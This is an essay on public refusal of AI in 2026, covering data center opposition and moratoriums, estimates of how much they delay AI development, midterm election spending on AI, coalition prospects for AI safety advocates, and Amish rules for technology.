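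Projects also run late for reasons other than protest. Sightline Climate, a data company, warned in February that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists limited power, shortages of grid equipment and opposition as causes. According to Latitude Media (2026), Sightline found at least 16 GW of capacity planned for the year but only 5 GW under construction, and a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed where their power would come from. *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) describes similar findings by the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie, who saw American development slowing as the grid neared its limits.

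SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, disputes the claim that half of the year's capacity is late. It accepts that some projects are in trouble, but says careless analysts treat press releases for enormous sites as real plans and misunderstand how long construction takes. If it is right, the same mistake could inflate estimates of what protesters have stopped, because a project that existed only in a press release would never have supplied computing power.

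### Ballot measures and moratoriums

On November 3, 2026, the side that favored limits on data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

The 40 results differ greatly in force. Five imposed full bans and 12 imposed partial ones, some of which cover only large data centers. Three Maine towns adopted six-month moratoriums. Nine measures were advisory and did not bind officials. Most of the others dealt with zoning or gave voters a say over particular developments. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused four times to rezone land for industrial use. The list is probably incomplete, because it includes only four Maine measures and O'Connor counted eight Maine towns that passed bans that day.

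Ohio held 21 of the votes and already has more than 200 data centers, so many of its voters have seen one. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several Ohio bans passed with more than 70% of the vote. Towns that hold such votes aren't typical, because opponents often have to organize to get a measure onto the ballot. Mahoney found that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. But opposition in Ohio goes well beyond those towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

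Many local governments now restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one there. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion site in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, and that Independence County, Arkansas, stopped data centers through 2031 because of concerns about its water. In California's San Gabriel Valley, Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park have passed temporary moratoriums and Alhambra has banned data centers, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Such a moratorium removes a place where a developer might have gone after a refusal next door, though it stops no project already proposed.

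States can close far more land to data centers at once. Maine's legislature passed a bill in the spring to pause data center construction until November 2027 (MultiState, 2026), but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She objected that it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

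New York became the first state with a data center moratorium. Its legislature passed a one-year pause on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill needed more work, and on July 14 she issued an executive order instead. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more (Linklaters, 2026). It exempts projects if the state had already accepted their applications for certain permits as complete (Randolph, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, 2026). In December, lawmakers were still pressing Hochul to sign stricter legislation (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

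New York's order probably does little harm to AI developers. Nearly 12 GW of data center projects were waiting for grid connections in the state, but the biggest AI companies had mostly chosen other states. A long pause in Texas or Georgia would hurt them much more, and the incoming governors of both states called for one during their campaigns.

### How much delay refusal could cause

Computing capacity is growing so fast that even a large loss may cause only a short delay. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

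Suppose that total capacity also doubles every nine months, and that opposition permanently removes a fraction *f* of it. Companies then have only 1 − *f* of the capacity they would otherwise have had, and they reach any given level late by

9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 / (1 − *f*)) months.

If opponents remove 20%, the remaining 80% has to grow by a factor of 1.25 to catch up. That takes about a third of a doubling, or 2.9 months.

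| Share of capacity that opposition removes | Delay in reaching a given level |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 75% | 18 months |

The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same pace and that opponents keep removing the same share. The second assumption is demanding, because the capacity they block would have to double every nine months. The calculation also assumes that companies can't replace what they lose, and that a lost megawatt matters equally whether a company would have used it to train a new model or to answer users' questions. Epoch AI's estimate counts chips sold, whether or not they are running. If chip supply is the limiting factor, blocking one site sends the same chips to another.

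Nobody knows the true value of *f*. The lasting loss is probably much smaller than it looks when Relae's $64 billion in a single quarter is compared with the roughly $750 billion that Schneier and Sanders say American companies are spending on data centers this year. A project's announced value may cover many years of spending, and some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway.

Opposition would matter more if it slowed the rate at which capacity grows. If capacity took 12 months to double instead of nine, a sixteenfold increase would take 48 months instead of 36, and the delay would grow with each further doubling. Local refusals could have that effect if they spread quickly enough to limit how much new power the industry can add each year.

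### Where the computing could go instead

A developer refused by one county can try another of the more than 3,000 in the United States. Companies have already expanded from established centers such as Northern Virginia into rural areas, but they have met opposition there too. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that rural residents have little experience with such projects and that public meetings there become heated. In some places, people organized in response to just a rumor of a data center. A developer can still find a willing county, but it may have to pay more for the site and wait longer for power.

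Developers can also move abroad, though they then face export controls, foreign politics and sometimes less reliable power. OpenAI and its partners are building a very large site in Abu Dhabi, where local voters can't stop it. Data Center Watch now also tracks opposition in Europe, Australia and South Africa, so developers may prefer countries where residents have the least say. That would be bad for AI safety because it could put powerful systems under governments that face less public scrutiny.

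Some companies build their own power supply to avoid waiting for the grid. SemiAnalysis describes a permitting impasse at a STACK Infrastructure and Oracle project that lasted until Bloom Energy, which makes on-site fuel cells, stepped in. Companies that generate power on site still need local permits, and TechSpot notes that plans for natural gas generators often create further opposition. In Memphis, Tennessee, groups led by Black residents have fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site.

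Better chips let a company do more computing with the electricity it already has. If each year's chips deliver 40% more computing per watt, a company that got no new power could still double its computing about every two years by replacing its old chips. That is much slower than doubling every nine months, but even a complete halt to new power would not freeze AI at its present level.

Developers can also choose which work to cut. For example, a company might use 40% of its computing to train models and run experiments and 60% to serve users. If it lost a fifth of the total, it could leave training and experiments untouched and cut the computing for users by a third, by raising prices or tightening limits on free accounts. It would lose revenue, and investors might object, but a company competing to build the most capable model may accept that for a while. In that case, refusal would mainly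 affect ordinary users and barely slow the development of advanced AI.

### Whether companies can absorb the losses

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders support communities that question data centers but doubt that these fights hurt AI companies much. Schneier and Sanders think the companies can win when a site matters to them and can do without many of the others. In their view, opponents do best against early, speculative proposals that were unlikely to go ahead, while well-funded projects at a later stage usually survive. The Trump administration has also signaled that it will override state objections and offer federal land.

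They give only one detailed example, Saline Township, but the Texas queue supports their point about speculation. Developers have asked to connect 474 GW there, more than they can possibly build, so stopping one of those projects may not hurt the industry at all.

The best reply is that a company may have dozens of proposals but only a few sites that can supply several hundred megawatts within two years. If residents block one of those, the company can't simply move to a town that welcomes data centers but has no spare electricity, and it has to join another queue. Sightline puts typical construction times at 12 to 18 months, so a company can't easily make up a lost year by building faster. Losing a second powered site would add to the delay.

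Whether a moratorium adds to the delay from a grid shortage depends on the order in which a project gets its approvals. Suppose a data center will wait three years for a grid connection, and a one-year moratorium on permits begins on the same day. The developer loses no time if it can get the permit while it waits for the connection. If the utility won't start work until the project has its permit, the data center opens after four years instead of three. New York's moratorium probably delays some projects and not others, since many of the projects there were waiting for the grid anyway.

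Schneier and Sanders also think demand for large data centers may fall. Chinese laboratories such as Z.ai are making capable models smaller and cheaper to run, and people can already run some models on their own computers. If that continues, towns will lose leverage over how people use AI. They may keep more leverage over the training of the most advanced models, which still takes enormous computing power.

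Their larger complaint is that arguments over land and water distract from the wealth and political power of AI companies, which they consider the greatest risk. They regard the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over safety laws as mostly marketing. This view is too dismissive, given how many researchers outside both companies worry about losing control of advanced AI. But their proposal to tax AI computation has one advantage over local bans, because a company couldn't escape a national tax by moving to the next county.

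A tax would still treat dangerous and harmless computing alike, as do most restrictions that communities have passed. New York's order applies to any new data center of 50 MW or more, whether it would train a frontier model or stream films. Hochul told regulators to write standards for these data centers' energy use, water use and effect on the environment. A developer could meet all those standards without letting an outside expert test the model it trains there.

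## Whether refusers form a constituency for AI safety

A law could require that outside test, but legislators would need a reason to pass it. People who fight data centers, bargain over AI at work or keep chatbots away from their children greatly outnumber those who campaign for AI safety. If they wanted the same laws, their votes could give legislators that reason.

Refusers form a constituency for AI safety if they meet three conditions. Their demands must reduce a serious risk from advanced AI, which a demand for lower electricity bills does not. They must influence decisions about advanced AI itself, such as what a developer has to prove before releasing a model, and not only what gets built near a particular town. They must also stay involved after their original grievance is settled.

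### The groups and what they want

Data center opponents are the easiest refusers to mobilize. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a September 2025 planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. These meetings usually drew about three people, but hundreds came to this one. More than a hundred spoke against a proposed data center, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew. But nearly two thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and the factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition. This suggests that most of these residents object to having a large building near their homes.

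Unions have far more members and steady income from dues, but no agreed position on advanced AI. Brian Merchant, who writes the AI and labor newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, probably couldn't say clearly what AI policy should achieve. Unions mostly seek contract terms like those of the Hollywood writers. Artists want consent and payment when developers train on their work. Parents' groups want age limits, safer chatbots and the right to sue.

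Religious conservatives share many of the parents' concerns, and some also worry about losing control of AI. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump in favor of American AI but urged him not to let it escape human control. Humans First, whose organizers come from the populist right, is trying to build a movement around these concerns.

PauseAI and StopAI already make demands about advanced AI. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause training of the most powerful systems until developers can show those systems are safe. StopAI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In March 2026 about 200 people joined a San Francisco march called Stop the AI Race, which Understanding AI calls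 the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier protests had drawn about 25 people.

| Group | Main demand | Size | Main funding | Effect on risk from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center opponents | Fewer data centers nearby, lower bills | 833 local groups in early 2026 | Residents' own time and money | Small, unless bans cover most of the country |
| Unions | Limits on AI at work | About 15 million members in the AFL-CIO | Dues | Indirect, by keeping human expertise |
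| Parents | Safer chatbots for children | Many small groups | Donations | Some, if testing and liability rules cover advanced models |
| Artists | Consent and payment for training data | About 160,000 in the actors' union | Dues | Small |
| Religious conservatives | Protection of children and human dignity | Millions of churchgoers, few organized on AI | Churches and donors | Depends on the law they back |
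| PauseAI, StopAI | A pause or a ban | Tens to hundreds at protests | Donations | Large, if the major AI powers took part |

So the largest groups mostly ask for things that would do little to reduce the worst risks, and the groups whose demands are most relevant to those risks are tiny.

Safety protesters have partly made up for their small numbers by choosing whom to address. Michaël Trazzi, who organized the San Francisco march, aimed it at Anthropic's employees. In 2025 he and another protester had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind for two and a half weeks, asking Google to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to stop too. Google never agreed, but four months later a journalist asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined, and he answered, "I think so." This answer required no concession from him because his rivals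 had not agreed to pause either.

### Where the demands meet

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban data center construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation." That condition makes the bill more than a national version of a town moratorium. Residents would get relief at once, and AI companies, which need new data centers, would have a reason to help Congress agree on a law. Advocates for safety, workers and children could each try to get their demands into that law.

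The bill does not define what would count as comprehensive, so Congress could end the ban by passing a law that did little about advanced AI. The bill had no chance of passing in the Congress where it was introduced, but it drew some sympathy across party lines. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, said it was getting at a "real concern people have."

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, religious leaders and artists. Signing a statement requires little of people, but the list shows that those who oppose superintelligence for very different reasons can still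 agree on a statement about it. Ordinary voters may be receptive too. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

### Is the danger real or hype?

The groups disagree most sharply about whether warnings of extinction are sincere. Many people on the left think that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, and that talk of machines taking over helps sell them. AI safety advocates, by contrast, worry about AI because they think it is improving so fast. Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks about human survival were "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

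Suspicion of AI companies' warnings has some basis, because companies profit from looking powerful. When Anthropic filed to sell shares, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that it was warning of catastrophe while planning the largest such sale in history (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). But a company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and Hinton and Bengio have given the same warning without a product to sell.

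People can support the same law without settling this dispute. A mandatory test for dangerous abilities is needed if a model is as capable as its developer says, and if the model is weaker, the test will show that and burden the developer little. A total pause is harder to agree on, because people who regard AI as a bubble may expect development to stop by itself.

The dispute does damage when the groups hold events together. In February 2026, PauseAI and a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug, jointly organized a protest in Britain. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended because he fears human extinction, wrote that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the mood was generic hostility to big technology companies. The camps have also backed opposing candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a campaign group led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Representative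 Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders.

AI safety advocates are also divided. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. A data center ban would fit the first aim much better than the second.

### What moved the state laws

In 2025 a mixed coalition influenced a national decision about AI. Republicans in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. State attorneys general from both parties objected, as did children's advocates, musicians, religious conservatives and AI safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the freeze and exempted laws on children's safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. She withdrew from it a day later,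 and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan.

The vote left states free to pass laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. This defensive victory was easier to win because each group only had to want its own state law to survive. Blackburn's compromise could have split the coalition, since parents and musicians would have kept their laws while AI safety groups lost theirs. Trump attacked state AI laws again that December with an executive order. *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* argues that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states and turned AI into a wedge issue for the coming elections.

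California had by then enacted SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Public refusal played little visible part in its passage. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, even though the actors' union had endorsed it, and had then asked a panel of experts for advice. When he signed SB 53 in September 2025, he presented it as building on their report. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, had fought for both bills, but between the veto and the signature, the text and the attitude of some of the industry were the main things that changed.

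Public pressure is easier to see in New York. More than 150 parents signed a letter asking Governor Kathy Hochul to approve the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, without changes. She signed it in December 2025, but only after getting changes that brought it closer to California's law. Andrew Gounardes, its sponsor in the state senate, celebrated the result as a defeat for Big Tech's lobbyists. The parents' letter didn't prevent the changes, but it may have made a veto more embarrassing.

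Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for an American state. More people were angry about AI by then, so voter pressure could have mattered more than in the other two states. The timing alone doesn't show that it did, because Illinois legislators could also build on two existing laws.

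In all three states, then, public anger is at best part of the reason the laws passed. Specialists wrote the bills, and legislators already interested in AI safety sponsored them. Laws like these can pass while most voters pay no attention, but the companies would fight much harder against a stronger law, such as one that creates a power to block a dangerous model.

### Money in the midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections were the first in which campaign groups spent heavily on AI as an issue. Most used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the spenders into three camps.

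Leading the Future represents investors and executives who want light regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers and supports candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to its affiliated nonprofit, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attack politicians they see as allies of the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' and professors' unions and on employees of AI companies.

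By Gage's figures, AI-focused groups spent $72.3 million. The safety and populist side, which wanted more regulation, spent $44.4 million of that, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Some of the largest donors to the safety and populist side came from a leading developer, which makes the alliance between safety and populist groups awkward. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make money from the AI industry "politically toxic," which would hurt Public First as well as Leading the Future.

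Leading the Future, an industry-funded group, was meant to frighten legislators away from regulating AI. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who favored regulation. The strategy was mainly tested on AI in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in the state assembly, was running. Sledge found that the two largest networks together spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all their primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

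The industry then became cautious. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to closely contested races in the general election. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, although its network had reported $34 million in cash on hand. By Gage's count, it entered three competitive races and lost them all. The largest was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews defeated a candidate she called "Data Center Darline." Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

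The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, but most of its Republicans lost. The populist groups did best, and all 11 of the targets Gage lists for them were defeated. But nearly all of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and she warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

Victory counts can also mislead when a group chooses easy races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% for 2026 but won only 10 of the 18 competitive races. The same caution should apply when AI safety groups count their wins.

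### Did AI decide votes?

Many candidates behaved as if the issue mattered. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). One advertisement in Montana featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Republicans joined in, and a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers.

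Some politicians changed course. In November 2025, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, joined Google's chief executive to announce a $40 billion investment in the state. In 2026 he called for the audit that delayed data centers there. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on an immediate moratorium, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Sanders, who had long attacked technology companies over jobs and inequality, now also warns about human survival.

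Analysts disagree about how much voters cared about AI and data centers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in a New York Times/Siena poll shortly before the election, fewer than 0.5% named either as the most important issue, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem.

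These figures are consistent because a person can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more people in the 56% poll cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI. Voters also tend to give respectable reasons for choices they would have made anyway. None of these polls measures how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI.

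Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI had a small but meaningful effect, mostly by feeding worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills. This reading is the most convincing because it fits both AI's low rank in open questions and the campaigns' willingness to spend money on it.

But a constituency can be powerful without being large. Carson, who leads Public First, says politics involves "stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the electorate." Gun control and abortion have rarely been most people's first concern, but candidates fear the minority who vote on those issues alone. The AI equivalent would be voters who vote against any candidate opposed to mandatory safety tests. So far there is much better evidence of voters who reject data centers.

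The election may still matter a great deal for advanced AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided votes outside some local contests, but expects Congress to pass a strong law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful frontier models. The Democratic majorities are large, and legislators have less reason to fear the industry's money. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote an earlier frontier AI bill with a Republican, has her own reasons to read the result that way. President Trump would also have to sign any such law, unless two thirds of both chambers voted to override him.

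If Congress does pass it, refusers will have contributed mainly by making the subject safe for politicians to take up.

### The case for an alliance

AI safety advocates can't win many elections by themselves. Their largest march drew 200 people, so they need allies if they want Congress to confront some of the richest companies in the world. Data center opponents have local organizers in nearly every state and have learned how to fill meetings, collect signatures and defeat officials. Unions have lobbyists and money.

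Some of these allies already care about more than their original complaint. The actors' union endorsed SB 1047 even though the bill did nothing for its members' contracts. Some residents who oppose a data center also talk about where AI is heading. A local campaign may be the first time they have thought of AI as something people can vote on. An AI safety advocate who helps them with a zoning hearing may later persuade them to call a senator.

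Timing also favors an alliance. A frontier AI law would have its best chance while officials are eager to act on AI, and the public's anger and the Democrats' majority may not last.

### Masley's objections

Andy Masley, an effective altruist who worries about advanced AI, is known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's water and energy use. He thinks the data center backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he stresses that he is unsure.

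He cites a Heatmap poll that let people explain in their own words why they opposed data centers. Very few gave a reason related to AI safety. He accepts that these opponents are potential allies, but sees no reason to expect them to come to support safety policies on their own.

He also doubts that local bans slow the dangerous part of AI development. He estimates that companies train frontier models on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of none that opponents have blocked. He argues that restrictions on other sites mostly affect ordinary users. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere.

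Masley's most important political objection is that voters may regard a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules for frontier developers. A politician who passes a moratorium can then claim to have dealt with AI, and a colleague who proposes model testing will seem to be asking for an unnecessary second law.

He thinks bad arguments do further harm. People who believe that a chatbot wastes enormous resources tend to conclude that it is useless, and people who think AI is useless won't take its dangers seriously. He cites a widely read headline that linked dry taps to a data center's water use, when the story was about damage during construction. He thinks AI safety advocates should not repeat such claims even when doing so helps their cause. Advocates are already asking the public to believe something extraordinary about the future, and people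 who catch them exaggerating about water will have less reason to trust them about extinction. Weak statistics would also attract recruits who don't care whether an argument is true.

He makes one large exception, for a backlash that grew into a national moratorium. He thinks that might be good policy if strict export controls kept the computing from moving to China.

### How strong are the objections?

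Masley is right about the statistics on bottles of water per prompt, but AI safety advocates can ally with residents without repeating them, because residents have sounder complaints. Data centers use a great deal of electricity, and utilities sometimes spread the cost of new equipment across all their customers. The alliance may still be uncomfortable, since press accounts cite water most often as the reason for local opposition, and honest advocates will sometimes have to disagree with the people whose help they want.

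His estimate of the delay has looked less decisive since November. It covers only one state, and Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity. In the extreme case where all the world's growth was American, capacity would otherwise double every nine months, and moratoriums removed 45% of one year's additions, capacity would grow by a factor of 1.84 that year instead of 2.52, putting companies about four months behind. The true delay would be shorter, because much of the growth is elsewhere and developers would protect their training campuses first, but it could still be far longer than ten hours.

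The evidence on political credit is mixed. New York's legislature passed both the RAISE Act and a data center moratorium, so passing one did not rule out the other there. But the RAISE Act came first, so this case does not test Masley's worry, which is about what happens after a moratorium. The Sanders bill would partly address this worry because it makes the moratorium depend on a wider law. Newsroom America summarizes a similar warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton, who notes that Congress never turned its anger at social media into meaningful regulation.

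That history is a good reason for AI safety advocates to have a bill ready. Legislators who want to look tough will choose from the available proposals, and a ban on construction is the easiest to explain.

### Partisan sorting

A national poll from September 2026 suggests that AI is dividing the parties, but not yet on the questions most relevant to safety. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults surveyed held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on that, and they also agreed about protecting workers.

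*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the environment mattered more to Democrats, while competition with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans. A coalition that talks mainly about pollution therefore risks losing Republicans, who may stay if it talks about human control instead. This is a reason for AI safety advocates to lead with their own concern about control rather than with environmental arguments.

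Neither party has a clear lead on AI. When asked which would handle it better, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. But the midterms may change this. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost, so the next Congress will have fewer Republicans who want strict AI rules. If Democrats pass such rules over Trump's objections, Republican voters may come to see them as a Democratic cause.

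Opinion on climate change split along party lines in the United States. In 1997 about half of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans. The 22-point partisan gap over the speed of AI is smaller, and it could still shrink if Republican politicians keep attacking data centers.

### Concessions

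Companies can also settle with one group at a time. Microsoft and other large builders of data centers have promised not to pass higher electricity costs on to households. These promises had not satisfied many voters by November, when nearly every local measure to limit data centers passed, but people may not have believed them. A binding rule that lowered bills, or a payment to every household near a data center, would be a stronger test of whether opponents stay opposed.

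Jobs can also divide the coalition. Construction unions gain work from data centers that other residents want to stop, while unions of office workers and writers fear what the models trained there will do. A developer that hires union builders may win over part of organized labor without limiting AI.

Winning can also end a grievance. Understanding AI warns that when a township defeats its data center, its organizers may go home. The groups that have promised to continue are mostly professional. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) describes one such effort to respond to voters' concerns before the 2028 presidential election, and the super PACs on both sides say they will stay active. Professionals can keep attention on an issue between elections, but legislators will eventually want to know whether any voters still support them.

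### Radical factions

Activists often fear that a radical group will discredit the rest of its movement. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, a total of 2,772 participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another faction of the same movement. The researchers kept the moderate group the same and varied whether the other faction was radical.

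Participants supported the moderate group more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

A later study looked at a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The change was small, and other news that week could have contributed.

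Extreme protests can still reduce support for the people who carry them out, as Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). The gain for moderates also depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments read a clear description of each faction, but few voters could explain how PauseAI differs from StopAI. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone who had been associated with StopAI. StopAI disowned him, but a person who saw only the headline might have blamed every AI protester.

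In the 2022 experiments, a radical demand by itself did not win moderates any more support. This casts doubt on some campaigners' hope that calling for a total ban on advanced AI will make mandatory testing look moderate.

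## Religious communities that set their own technology rules

A religious community can restrict its own members' technology without outside approval, whereas a campaign for AI laws needs politicians to act. The Old Order Amish have restricted technology for more than a century. Strictly Orthodox Haredi Jews have spent years trying to control their members' internet use and are now trying to do the same with AI. Both groups have much more control over their members than any boycott campaign has over its supporters. If communities like these can't keep AI out, looser groups of refusers probably can't either.

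### How an Amish district decides

The Amish are Christians who trace their churches to Jakob Ammann, a reformer in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. They accept some new technology, though outsiders often assume that they reject all of it. Michigan Public's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013) describes a family in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, with three horse-drawn buggies, all with electric lights and one with battery-powered windshield wipers.

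Each Amish district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, sets its own rules rather than following a national body. These rules, called the Ordnung (German for "order"), cover clothing, leisure and much else besides technology. Few districts write them down, so members usually learn them by example and word of mouth. Old Order districts forbid members to own cars, televisions or personal computers, or to connect their homes to the public electricity grid, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*.

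There may be no rule for newer devices. The historian Steven Nolt describes the usual process in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Somebody starts using the device, often for business. Neighbors discuss it and consider what nearby districts think, because a district wants to stay in fellowship with the others. After this informal trial, which can last months or years, the district may accept the device or ask the people who tried it to stop.

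Twice a year, before the spring and fall communion services, members meet formally to review and affirm the Ordnung. All baptized adults have an equal vote, although only men can be leaders. A district that can't reach agreement may put off communion, so members feel strong pressure to settle their differences. Anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. But because the meetings mostly reaffirm old customs, members have a good deal of freedom to experiment with things no custom covers.

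An Amish bishop can't make rules by himself. His main power is to choose which issues come to a vote, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*. He can delay a change by keeping it off the agenda, or let one spread by ignoring it. If he misjudges his members, he can lose them. Lindsay Ems's *Amish Workarounds* (2014) recounts a dispute over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Most members wanted the refrigerators, but some leaders didn't. Many churches adopted them, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to start a stricter community in Michigan.

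Amish people promise to obey the Ordnung when they are baptized as young adults. Those who break the promise face church discipline and possibly excommunication, after which other members shun them. Shunning is a severe punishment for people whose family, friends and work are all Amish.

### One telephone

The Amish can accept some uses of a technology and reject others, as they did with the telephone. In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County had telephones at home. Gossip on the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families gave up their service together. They still needed to make some calls, so neighbors built shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes.

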